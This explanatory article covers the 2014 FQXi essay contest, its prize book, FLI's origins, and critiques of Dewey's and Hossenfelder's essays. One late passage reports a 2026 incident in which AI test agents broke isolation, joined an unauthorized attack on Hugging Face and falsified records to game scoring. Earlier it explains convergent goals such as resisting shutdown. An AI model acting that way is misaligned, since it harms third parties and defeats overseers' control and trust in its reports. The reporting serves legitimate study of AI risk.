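# How Should Humanity Steer the Future? The 2014 FQXi essay contest and the book of its winning essays

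## The contest, the book and the founding of the Future of Life Institute

*How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* is a collection of essays on the long-term prospects of civilization. It grew out of a public contest that the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) held under the same title in 2014. FQXi is a nonprofit that has funded research on the foundations of physics and cosmology since 2006, favoring questions that ordinary funding agencies tend to pass over. Anyone may enter its essay contests, and professional physicists compete with amateurs.

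The 2014 contest drew 155 entries. In 2016 Springer published fourteen of the winning essays as *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, edited by Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Brendan Foster and Zeeya Merali, who worked for FQXi. The editors had invited the contributors to expand their essays for a scientific readership. The book's proposals range from school lessons in meditation to a store of human knowledge with an outpost on the Moon. One contributor, Daniel Dewey, asked governments to fund research on the dangers of artificial intelligence and biological engineering.

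The editors also write that the contest inspired the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI became one of the best-known organizations campaigning on AI.

### The question and the rules

FQXi accepted entries from January 9 to April 18, 2014. The full terms survive in a reprint of the official rules on the blog African Prospects, *Foundational Questions Institute's Essay Contest* (2014). FQXi complained that literature and film are full of dystopias, and worried that prophecies of doom might fulfil themselves. It therefore asked entrants to describe the best state humanity can realistically achieve, how to get there, and who would carry out the plan. Entrants also had to consider what technology the plan relied on, what risks that technology brought and how to reduce them. "Technology" included practices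 and techniques, so an essay on meditation could qualify.

Judges based one third of an essay's score on its relevance to the theme and two thirds on how interesting it was. FQXi defined an interesting essay as one that was original, as rigorous as a published work or a grant proposal, and readable for an educated person outside the field. Judges did not score feasibility separately, so a striking plan could do well even if nobody had the means to carry it out.

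FQXi also told entrants to touch on physics, cosmology or a closely related field such as mathematics or the study of complex systems. That condition accounts for some odd passages in the book. Tejinder Singh approaches meditation through the second law of thermodynamics, and Georgina Parry interrupts a short story to explain Bernoulli's principle.

FQXi members and entrants rated the essays from 1 to 10 until May 30, and their ratings largely determined the finalists, of which there were about forty. An FQXi member's essay advanced to the final round automatically if the member had rated and commented on five others. A panel of judges, whose names FQXi kept secret, then ranked the finalists.

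FQXi advertised one first prize of $10,000, two second prizes of $5,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000. The judges awarded one first prize, two second, six third and five fourth. FQXi also lists special commendations for Robin Hanson and Laurence Hitterdale, which the book leaves out. The rules reserved these commendations for "non-professional and/or non-academic" entrants, although Hanson is an economics professor.

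Much of what the entrants feared counts as existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, defined this as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The definition covers a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed a billion people if civilization recovered.

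The entries were anxious, although FQXi had hoped for optimism. Rick Searle, one of the winners, surveyed them in Utopia or Dystopia's *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?* and found one common theme, that the 21st century would make or break humanity. Hitterdale and another winner, George Gantz, both quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. Rees's estimate is a personal judgment that can't be confirmed from past cases.

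### The fourteen essays

| Author | Essay | Prize | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabine Hossenfelder | How to Save the World | First | People will act on global problems only when information about consequences is almost effortless to use. |
| Daniel Dewey | Crucial Phenomena | Second | Governments should invest in research on possible threats from AI and biological engineering. |
| Jens Niemeyer | How to Avoid Steering Blindly | Second | Humanity needs a store of knowledge that survives a global disaster and helps survivors rebuild. |
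| Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra | The Leverage and Centrality of Mind | Third | Strengthening the human mind prepares humanity for catastrophes of every kind. |
| Mohammed Khalil | Improving Science for a Better Future | Third | Better training, publishing and checking of results would speed up solutions to urgent problems. |
| Travis Norsen | Back to the Future | Third | Students who learn science through its past controversies will be better at settling new ones. |
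| Dean Rickles | A Participatory Future of Humanity | Third | People underestimate their power over the future, and ideas from quantum mechanics and the philosophy of time can correct this. |
| Rick Searle | The Cartography of the Future | Third | Utopian thinking and small social experiments can restore the sense that people choose how technology develops. |
| Tejinder Singh | Enlightenment Is Not for the Buddha Alone | Third | Training people to live in the present would calm the anxious, hostile thinking that blocks progress. |
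| Tommaso Bolognesi | Humanity Is Much More than the Sum of Humans | Fourth | Simulations that draw on existing data could explore humanity's far future. |
| Jonathan Dickau | Recognizing the Value of Play | Fourth | Playful exploration drives learning and discovery, so schools and laboratories should make room for it. |
| George Gantz | The Tip of the Spear | Fourth | Institutions must reward cooperation and empathy if humanity is to survive its own power, or contact with aliens. |
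| Flavio Mercati | U-Turn or U Die | Fourth | Settlers on other planets will need Earth's species, so humanity must stop destroying them. |
| Georgina Parry | Smooth Seas Do Not Make Good Sailors | Fourth | In a short story, self-sufficient sanctuaries carry a large, stable population through climate collapse. |

Norsen, Dickau and Khalil want to change how people learn and practice science. Norsen, a physicist at Smith College, complains that textbooks print the conclusions of science and leave out the disputes that led to them. In his view, argument and testing make a conclusion scientific, so a course that omits them is to that extent dogmatic and teaches students to avoid open questions.

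One of Norsen's two main examples is the choice between Ptolemy's theory, which puts the Earth at the center of the heavens, and Copernicus's, which puts the Sun there. In Ptolemy's system, Mars rides on a small circle, the epicycle, whose center travels around the Earth. The position of Mars relative to the Earth is the sum of two arrows, *r* = *d* + *e*, where *d* runs from the Earth to the center of the epicycle and *e* from there to Mars. Copernicus also adds two arrows, *r* = *s* + *p*, where *s* runs from the Earth to the Sun and *p* from the Sun to Mars. If *e* equals *s* and *d* equals *p*, the sums are the same. In their simplest versions, the two theories put Mars at the same place in the sky, so measuring its position could not show which was right. Strong evidence came generations later, when Galileo saw with a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which is impossible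 in Ptolemy's system.

Norsen thinks quantum mechanics is in a similar state today. Rival accounts of what the theory means give the same predictions, and teachers discourage students from asking which is true. The history is a good argument for teaching the controversies. The evidence that such teaching would also produce more innovators is much weaker, because the classroom studies Norsen cites deal mainly with students' attitudes to science and their understanding of it, rather than with whether they go on to make discoveries.

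Dickau's evidence for the value of play comes partly from developmental psychology. Judy DeLoache found that children under about two and a half will try to climb into toy cars far too small for them, and that they stop making this mistake as they learn to use symbols. Dickau infers that playful exploration teaches children to judge dimensions, and that this skill prepares them for abstract thought. The rest of the evidence is testimony from eminent physicists, such as Anton Zeilinger, who recalled telling employers, "If you want results, don't expect results." Conferences seldom invite researchers whose play led to no discovery, so such stories cannot show how often play leads to discoveries. Dickau also blames competition on a primitive "lizard brain", an idea about brain evolution that neuroscientists have largely abandoned.

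Khalil, by contrast, offers sixteen areas for reform and cites many figures. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six. The journal *Science* sent a deliberately flawed paper to 304 open-access journals, and 60 percent accepted it. Khalil wants researchers to publish failed experiments, companies to repeat the studies they rely on, and specialists to maintain Wikipedia-style review articles that anyone in the field can update.

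These are among the most practical proposals in the book, and they would help whatever the future brings. Khalil is less convincing on politics. He wants governments to obey committees made up mostly of scientists, because he believes only observation and experiment affect scientists' judgment. Yet when he discusses unreliable research, he describes scientists who unconsciously ignore results that contradict their claims. He also treats faster discovery as always good and does not ask whether some discoveries might add to the dangers.

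Singh, a physicist at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, argues that the trouble lies in the mind itself. People remember the past and imagine the future, and most of their thinking is repetitive "thought noise" that breeds fear, greed and hatred. Singh says meditation quiets this noise, and proposes giving about a tenth of school teaching to "life skills", with further classes at universities and workplaces. Singh admits that the governments that would have to approve this are made up of people educated in the old schools. Later evidence is discouraging for the school plan. In the MYRIAD trial, reported by Willem Kuyken and colleagues in 2022, mindfulness lessons in British secondary schools did no more for pupils' mental health than the schools' usual teaching, though the trial did not test the many years of training that Singh has in mind.

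Gantz, a retired business executive, argues that institutions matter most. Natural selection once favored cooperative humans, but technology has weakened that pressure, and institutions now compete in an environment that people design. He says people should design it so that honest institutions flourish and cheating ones fail. He supports this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Gantz writes that humans solved it through trust. In a single round, though, a player who trusts the other still does better by betraying them. Cooperation becomes rational when the players expect to meet again or when someone punishes cheating, and Gantz says little about who would punish cheats among states or global companies.

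Parry's story follows a girl named Grace through a day in Sanctuary 2739, one of thousands of shelters that hold ten billion people with no population growth. Its central lesson is that exponential growth quickly fills any added space. If bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon, the bottle is half full at 11:59, and three more bottles will be full by 12:02. The human population no longer grows like this, as Mercati notes in the same book, citing an estimate that it would level off at around nine billion. Growth in consumption per person is a harder problem. The drawback of Parry's world, mentioned only in passing, is that would-be parents must pass an examination and most people are permanently sterile by 25. Parry presents the arrangement as a freely chosen "dedication", but the reader never meets anyone who refused it.

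### Did the contest lead to FLI?

According to Aguirre and colleagues, the success of the contest and the urgency of the issues it raised "inspired the foundation of a separate body", FLI. This claim, as stated, is hard to reconcile with the dates.

- **January 9, 2014.** FQXi opens the contest. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is one of its sponsors.
- **February 10.** Sandberg (2014), in *Essay contest*, forwards the call from FHI to a futurist mailing list.
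- **April 18.** Entries close.
- **May 24.** FLI holds its public launch in an auditorium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, records.
- **May 30.** Community voting ends.
- **About August 31.** FQXi is due to notify the winners. ISTI-CNR (2014), Bolognesi's research institute in Italy, dates its notice of his prize September 1.
- **November 27.** Galef (2014), in *November 2014 Newsletter*, tells FLI's subscribers about the winning essays.

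FLI was therefore operating publicly three months before anyone knew who had won. It was founded even earlier, in March 2014 according to Wikipedia, while entries were still arriving. If "success" means the prize-winning essays, the editors' sentence is false. Taking it to mean the number of entries is also strained, because FQXi gave itself until about April 28 to post the last of them, less than four weeks before the launch. By then the organizers had secured a panel that included the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and the geneticist George Church, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the event in advance, it already described all three as board members.

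The dates fit the weaker claim that the same few people planned the contest and the institute, and that work on one probably encouraged them to set up the other. The preface thanks Max Tegmark, an MIT cosmologist and FQXi's scientific director, for helping to develop the contest, and thanks Tallinn as a partner. Tegmark, Tallinn and Aguirre then founded FLI with Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

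The wording of FLI's first mission statement supports the same conclusion. The statement appears in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had also helped to found. FLI promised to support "optimistic visions of the future" and ways for humanity "to steer its own course" among new technologies. In its call for essays, FQXi had regretted that optimistic visions were rare and asked how humanity should "steer its own course". FLI's founders thus seem to have taken over the contest's question, which existed in January, before there were any essays to learn from.

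By November FLI was also claiming a role in the contest. Galef described it as one "we ran in partnership with" FQXi, but the rules in African Prospects list Tallinn, two foundations and *Scientific American* as partners and do not mention FLI.

### FLI's turn to AI

FLI's first major project on AI came in January 2015, with a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter. The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and thousands of people signed it, many of them AI researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote a list of research priorities to accompany it. Dewey's role is at least one direct link between the book and the institute, since he had asked for research on AI risk in his essay and then helped write FLI's first agenda for it.

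Within days, Elon Musk pledged $10 million. In July 2015, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) called 2015 the year when "the beneficial AI movement went mainstream."

In their introduction, finished in 2015, the editors wrote that threats such as AI "have barely even entered serious public discussion", which was a fair description of early 2014, when FQXi wrote its question, but was out of date by the time the book went to press. Among the fourteen winners, only Dewey has a central claim that names AI as a danger, and Mercati wrote that the field had made "little progress" since Alan Turing. But in November 2014 Galef could already point readers to articles on AI risk in the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times*, and the editors mention FLI's AI initiatives in the paragraph after their remark.

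In 2026 FLI has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It calls itself "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000. Its work now extends well beyond grants. In March 2026 the governor of Florida directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from harmful AI companions. In 2025 Aguirre, FLI's executive director, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which urges governments to prevent anyone from building AI systems more capable than people in every area.

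## Dewey's argument for studying AI and biological risk first

In "Crucial Phenomena", Dewey argues that governments should fund research into the few facts about the world that most affect how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads. He credits most of the ideas to Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. His own contribution is to derive a research policy from their moral philosophy. He opens with the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs over lunch what the important problems in their field were and, some weeks later, why they weren't working on them. A chemist can reply that nobody would pay for the work, but a society can't, because it decides what to fund.

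### From value to size

Dewey's argument has three premises. The first is that more of a good thing is better, and additional amounts don't quickly lose their worth. The second is that value does not depend on the date, so a happy life in the year 20014 counts for as much as one today. The third is that the long-term future, meaning 2100 onward, could contain vastly more good things than the years before it, because the universe should remain usable for billions of years and technology could bring other planets and stars within reach. If these premises hold and people today can affect the long-term future at all, then doing so matters far more than anything they can do for the years up to 2100.

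An example with round numbers, which is not Dewey's, illustrates the difference in scale between the years before 2100 and the long-term future. A constant population of eight billion would live about 7 × 10¹¹ person-years from 2014 to 2100, and 8 × 10¹⁸ over a billion years. If a policy raises the chance of that billion-year future by one in a million, its expected gain is 8 × 10¹² person-years, or about twelve times the total from 2014 to 2100.

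Dewey starts with Bostrom's rule for action, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. But Bostrom defines such a catastrophe by the loss of "desirable" development, and people disagree about what is desirable. Dewey proposes a more concrete measure, the size of humanity's future, which is its duration multiplied by its breadth, meaning the matter, energy and other resources that humans control. A Large future is long and broad, and a Small one is short or narrow. Dewey's rule, Aim for Large, is to maximize the probability that the future is Large.

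Size can stand in for value only if the disasters that worry Bostrom are Small, so Dewey goes through the four kinds on Bostrom's list:

- **Extinction** ends humanity's duration.
- **Permanent stagnation** leaves people alive but unable to expand, so the future stays narrow.
- **Flawed realization** means that something goes wrong on the way to technological maturity. In its "ephemeral" form, civilization collapses soon afterwards and the future is Small. In its "unconsummated" form, civilization lasts and spreads but has lost something essential. Humans might, for example, replace themselves with intelligent machines and accidentally build them without conscious experience.
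- **Subsequent ruination** means that a civilization reaches maturity in good order and then wastes its potential. Bostrom thinks this less likely, and people today could do little about it.

Dewey concludes that the future's size captures everything except unconsummated realization, in which the future is enormous but nobody is there to enjoy it. He accepts this loss of nuance to get a rule that is easier to apply.

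### Crucial phenomena

Crucial phenomena are the patterns in the world that determine how people's choices make the future Large or Small. Dewey pictures a game in which Humanity's moves are its choices and Nature's moves are the facts. Humanity would play much better if it could see Nature's hand. The laws of plate tectonics have little bearing on this game, but the universe's expansion rate is very important because it determines how much matter humans can ever reach.

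He sorts the phenomena by what they affect and how:

| | Limiting (sets a boundary) | Transformative (determines what a choice leads to) |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | How long protons take to decay | Whether a particle accelerator could create a "strangelet" that turns the Earth into a lifeless lump of strange matter |
| **Breadth** | How much interstellar dust adds to the cost of reaching other solar systems | Whether self-copying space probes could waste large amounts of the resources in space |

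Knowing a limit is useful even if nobody can change it. For example, people who overestimate the time left may save resources for too long. But Dewey's two priorities, biological engineering and AI, are like the strangelet case, because a wrong guess about either could end in extinction.

Private hunches are a poor basis for decisions that affect everyone, so Dewey wants scientific evidence, which anyone can check and governments can legitimately act on. He asks governments to fund research on crucial phenomena, giving priority to those that have the largest effects and require the earliest decisions. FLI's 2015 grants for AI research were a private version of this policy.

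Dewey asks how easily an engineered organism could devastate humanity or the ecosystems people depend on. Natural mutation seems unlikely to produce an organism that could kill everyone. It may be that such organisms are rare, or that evolution explores only some of the possibilities and engineers will explore the others. Dewey acknowledges in a footnote on the "anthropic shadow" that the past is also a biased guide. If a plague had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors will tend to underestimate such risks.

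Dewey gives three reasons to expect sudden progress in AI. The first is an overhang. Suppose a skill requires fast computers and a good algorithm, and computers improve for decades before anyone finds the algorithm. Whoever finds it can immediately run it on far more computing power than it needs, so the system is very good at the skill from the start. The second is that children have a few abilities that let them learn many others from human culture, and an AI system with those abilities could quickly pick up skills from books and websites. The third, to which he gives the most weight, is the automation of AI research. Designing AI is a mental skill like any other, so AI systems should eventually be able to do it, and each improvement could then speed up the next. This idea, known as the intelligence explosion, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

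The outcome could be a system far more capable than any group of humans, and Dewey gives two reasons why people might accidentally misuse it with disastrous results. The first is that systems with very different tasks may share "convergent instrumental goals". A program for proving theorems and one for running a factory could both do more with extra computers, and neither can do its task if someone switches it off, so both have a reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. The second is that it is hard to specify a task that remains safe when an extremely capable system carries it out, because the instructions are likely to leave out things people care about.

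Dewey says only that all this is plausible. Some AI research might threaten extinction, or it might be purely beneficial, and he wants governments to find out which. His proposal is therefore much easier to defend than a prediction of disaster.

### Do the large numbers hold?

Philosophers have disputed each of the moral premises. Some hold that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad, and others discount the well-being of people in the far future. Value may also have a ceiling, an idea that MacAskill and Assadi (2026) find intuitive in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a hundred billion people living freely and happily in a restored natural world, and doubt that anyone should give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But if there is a ceiling, the value of helping someone today depends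 on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems absurd. Dewey asks only for "significant credence" in the importance of the long-term future, and refers readers to Beckstead rather than trying to settle these questions himself.

The philosopher David Thorstad largely grants the moral premises but disputes the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objects to treating a one-in-a-million change in humanity's long-run chances as small. If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the probability of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. That probability reaches one in a million only if *r* is no more than about 1.4 in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent. The policy in the illustration above would therefore have to make the world about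 a hundred thousand times safer and keep it that way for ten million centuries.

Suppose instead that the risk is 20 percent in every century, and that people today can lower it by one in a million, but only for their own century. On Thorstad's model, the expected gain is the reduction divided by the risk, 0.000001 / 0.2, or five millionths of a century. For eight billion people, that is about four million person-years rather than eight trillion. That still equals 50,000 lives of eighty years each, but it is no longer far larger than the gain from anything else people could do before 2100.

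It is also optimistic to assume a constant population of eight billion. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle below replacement level and only about thirty billion more people are ever born. He acknowledges that they are uncertain.

These corrections matter for Dewey's biological proposal. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by one percent. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20 percent per century and counted only this century's reduction in risk, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

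Some longtermists are not persuaded by Thorstad. In the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, Trammell wrote in 2025 that earlier work had already refuted every important argument Thorstad makes against the claim that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable. Thorstad himself says the large numbers would hold under the assumption that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Dewey does not state this assumption, but his comparison needs something like it. Research has one advantage over other precautions, since later centuries can keep using its discoveries, but nobody has shown that this could reduce risk a hundred-thousandfold.

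Dewey's policy can be justified without the large numbers, however. A pandemic or an AI accident that ended humanity would also kill everyone now alive, and governments spend money on reducing much smaller dangers. The philosophy mainly affects how much they should spend and what they should give up to do so.

### Would a Large future be a good one?

Aim for Large also has a problem, because, as Dewey says, not all Large futures are good. A tyranny that settled the galaxy would be Large, and so would a civilization that filled it with suffering. Dewey adds in a footnote that size has no value in itself, and that he is assuming "future humans will figure out how to do something good, given enough size."

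MacAskill and Assadi examine much the same assumption, starting from the comment by Bostrom that Dewey quotes. Bostrom suggested that futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, partly because a good enough civilization would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. They also consider the argument that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their money, so even a weak wish to do good would eventually direct most of their spending. But that wish might be misguided, and such people could spend all the money on endless temples to a favorite god.

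The difference affects practical decisions. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists have a one percent chance of killing everyone with biological weapons, and that a strong world government would remove this risk but make the future five percent worse through authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. Someone following maxipok would still accept, and so would someone following Aim for Large, because the loss of freedom does not make the future smaller.

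MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a numerical example of what a focus on survival can miss. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and the future after survival will be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which gains 2 percent of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk unchanged and making the future after survival as good as feasible would gain 72 percent, 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative but close to MacAskill's own views, and he concedes that improving the quality of the future is probably harder than preventing disaster.

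Dewey calls Aim for Large only a rule of thumb, and it can still be useful as one. A commenter in the forum discussion *Against Maxipok* similarly defends Bostrom's rule as a heuristic that may be valuable even if the strong version is false. It works best for choosing between survival and extinction, and badly for choosing between two ways of surviving.

Dewey's use of "humanity" is also unclear if AI ends up in control. MacAskill and Assadi describe a superintelligent AI that takes over and keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. Dewey defines breadth by the resources that humans control, so this future is Small, which seems right. But in his example of machines without experience, he calls humanity's future long and broad although the humans have gone, so he must be counting the machines as humanity. If machines do not count, that future is Small and his one exception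 disappears. His rule would then also treat a happy civilization of conscious machines as no better than extinction. MacAskill, by contrast, allows that a society run by AI systems could be close to the best possible if they had the right values. Dewey admits in another footnote that the definition of "humanity" is "surely normatively loaded and subject to debate". His measure is therefore less concrete than it looks, especially for AI, one of the two dangers he most wants governments to study.

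### Is biology still the more urgent danger?

In 2014 Dewey thought biology was plausibly the more urgent problem. Engineers were already creating new harmful agents, organisms escaped from the most secure laboratories "shockingly" often, and governments might soon lose the chance to regulate new techniques before they spread. AI still appeared far from two thresholds, by which he seems to mean learning skills from human culture and automating AI research. He added that AI risk was still somewhat urgent, because it might take much more work to solve and nobody knew which policies would help.

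AI is no longer far from either threshold. Language models learn many of their skills from human writing, much as Dewey described. For AI research, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It used eight open-ended problems from AI development and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The same separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every run. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

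The evidence for an intelligence explosion is less clear. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The problems also gave quick, easily checked feedback, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the faster trend continues and applies to the leading companies' research, one forecasting model's median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

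An incident in July 2026 also provides new evidence on accidents. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents joined in although they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

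The incident fits both of Dewey's reasons for expecting accidents. Agents with many different tasks converged on the same means, such as gaining information about the scoring and falsifying their records, and the tasks gave them an unintended incentive to cheat. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks and they were all trying to pass the same test.

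The evidence on biology is more mixed. In a 2025 trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks modeled on work with viruses, using either AI chatbots or the internet alone. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, which some people took as proof that the need for hands-on skill is a strong barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the notebooks and chat records for one of the tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials for it, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The chatbots had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find that AI helps more, though this reanalysis cannot show that it would.

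Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on amateurs' inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. Automation could further reduce the skill needed. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. However, people built and supplied the laboratory and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous there.

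Most of this research is about whether AI helps amateurs do biological work that could cause harm. None of these studies addresses Dewey's question of how badly an engineered organism, including one that escaped by accident, could damage humanity.

Dewey's test is how soon people must make the relevant decisions, and by that test AI now looks at least as urgent as biology. The two dangers have also begun to merge. Pappas reported in August 2026 that scientists are using AI to design new viruses and that regulation is falling behind (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*). Bettelheim and Owens (2026) add in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that biosecurity safeguards are hard to design without knowing how some AI systems will behave.

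## Essays that blame costly information and limited minds

Dewey wants governments to pay for knowledge that nobody has yet. Hossenfelder (2016), in *How to Save the World*, argues that humanity's main failure is that it doesn't use the knowledge it already has. Two other winning essays also attribute the problem to people rather than to any one technology. Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra blame the limits of the human brain, and Dean Rickles blames people's neglect of their own future selves.

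### Priority maps

Hossenfelder, a physicist then at the Nordita institute in Stockholm, starts from the fact that human brains did not evolve to foresee what billions of people do together. Information about this often exists, but finding and understanding it takes more effort than it is worth to any one person. She therefore thinks it useless to scold people for ignoring climate models, and calls the well-informed citizen "an utopia". She cites an experiment by Charles Ballew and Alexander Todorov, who showed people photographs of two unfamiliar candidates for a split second and asked which looked more competent. The candidate they chose was the winner in about 70 percent of the elections. Hossenfelder admits that her own opinion of politicians probably depends on the shape of their noses, because she doesn't have time to read their programs.

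Her remedy is to make good information as quick to use as a glance at a face. She proposes a priority map, a personal record of values that software compares with the likely effects of a decision. Users fill in questionnaires about their health, social life, politics, tastes and tolerance for risk, and decide which parts to share. Institutions that collect statistics and forecasts supply correlations between possible actions and those priorities. When the consequences of a decision are too remote to foresee, users consult the map beforehand and see at once how well the decision fits their priorities.

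Information also flows from people to institutions, which study the shared parts of the maps and people's decisions to find out where priorities conflict. Institutions can then change how society is organized. Before the 2008 mortgage crisis, some bankers and brokers felt sick about the loans they were making, but no statistic recorded the feeling. Hossenfelder thinks such a system might have given early warning of the crisis.

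She suggests checking a purchase against goals for health, the environment and the local economy, but gives no formula. In the simplest version, the software would multiply each goal's weight by the product's score on that goal (from −1 to 1) and add the results. The invented figures below compare winter tomatoes from a warm country with tomatoes from a heated greenhouse nearby.

| Goal | Weight | Imported | Local greenhouse |
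|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Environment | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Local economy | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Match** | | **0.26** | **0.28** |

The shopper would learn only that the local tomatoes fit slightly better. If thousands of shoppers had similar maps, the town could see that they want both local jobs and clean production, and might look for a greenhouse that runs on waste heat. But the result is fragile, because an institution that scored the environmental effect at −0.8 instead of −0.6 would lower the greenhouse's total to 0.22 and reverse the advice.

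Hossenfelder wants to introduce the maps in five steps:

1. Scientists record what they value in research and in colleagues, and use the maps to sort papers and job candidates.
2. Universities learn from the shared maps, so that their measures of success change as scientists' values change.
3. Everyone gets a map that includes social, political and personal values.
4. Institutions use the general maps to improve political and economic systems, then record how people react.
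5. Brain extensions replace the screen, and people feel directly whether a choice matches their priorities.

Scientists come first because the scheme depends on accurate research, and because Hossenfelder thinks academia judges research badly. She later helped to create something close to step one. Two programmers built the website SciMeter on a small FQXi grant, and it went online in 2018 (*SciMeter.org*, 2018). An update let users define their own measures of good research and rank authors by them. In *Measuring science the right way. Your way*, Hossenfelder (2019) wrote that changeable personal measures make "gaming impossible".

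That claim is too strong, because if most hiring committees chose similar measures, researchers would have the same reason as before to chase high scores. One reader objected that the site offered a sum of journal impact factors, which is a poor guide to any individual's work. Hossenfelder replied that nobody had to use it, but people who want effortless information tend to use the measures they are offered. She also had no money to extend the database beyond one collection of mostly physics papers, and the tool she described in 2019 was for individual users and lacked the feedback to universities that step two requires.

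### What voting advice tools show

Hossenfelder names voting advice websites as an existing ingredient of her plan, and political scientists have studied them closely. Users state their views on a list of policies, and the site ranks the parties by how well they agree. More than half of voters have used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

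Experiments that assign voting advice applications at random find much smaller effects on turnout than the early evidence suggested, or none. In that early evidence, which Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (22 studies, 73,673 participants), users' odds of reporting that they had voted were 1.87 times those of non-users. But people who look for voting advice are usually interested in politics already, so they may have been more likely to vote anyway.

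In the largest such experiment, *Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France around the 2024 European elections and invited a random half to use a tool. The invitation had no significant effect on whether people voted, how often they changed parties or what they knew about politics. Only about 40 percent of those invited started the questionnaire, which suggests that even a few minutes of effort is too much for many people.

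The tool did affect which party its users chose. Frese and colleagues compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's ranking with parties that narrowly missed first place, and found that coming first raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. In a study of more than 3,000 British voters in 2024, Germann and colleagues also found that users moved toward the parties the tool recommended. The effect faded but was still substantial after the election. The tool changed the votes of people who had been undecided, but it did not raise turnout.

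The evidence supports only half of Hossenfelder's theory. Easily accessible information helps people who are going to act anyway to act more in line with their values. But her theory also requires that such information overcome people's inertia, and there is little sign that it does.

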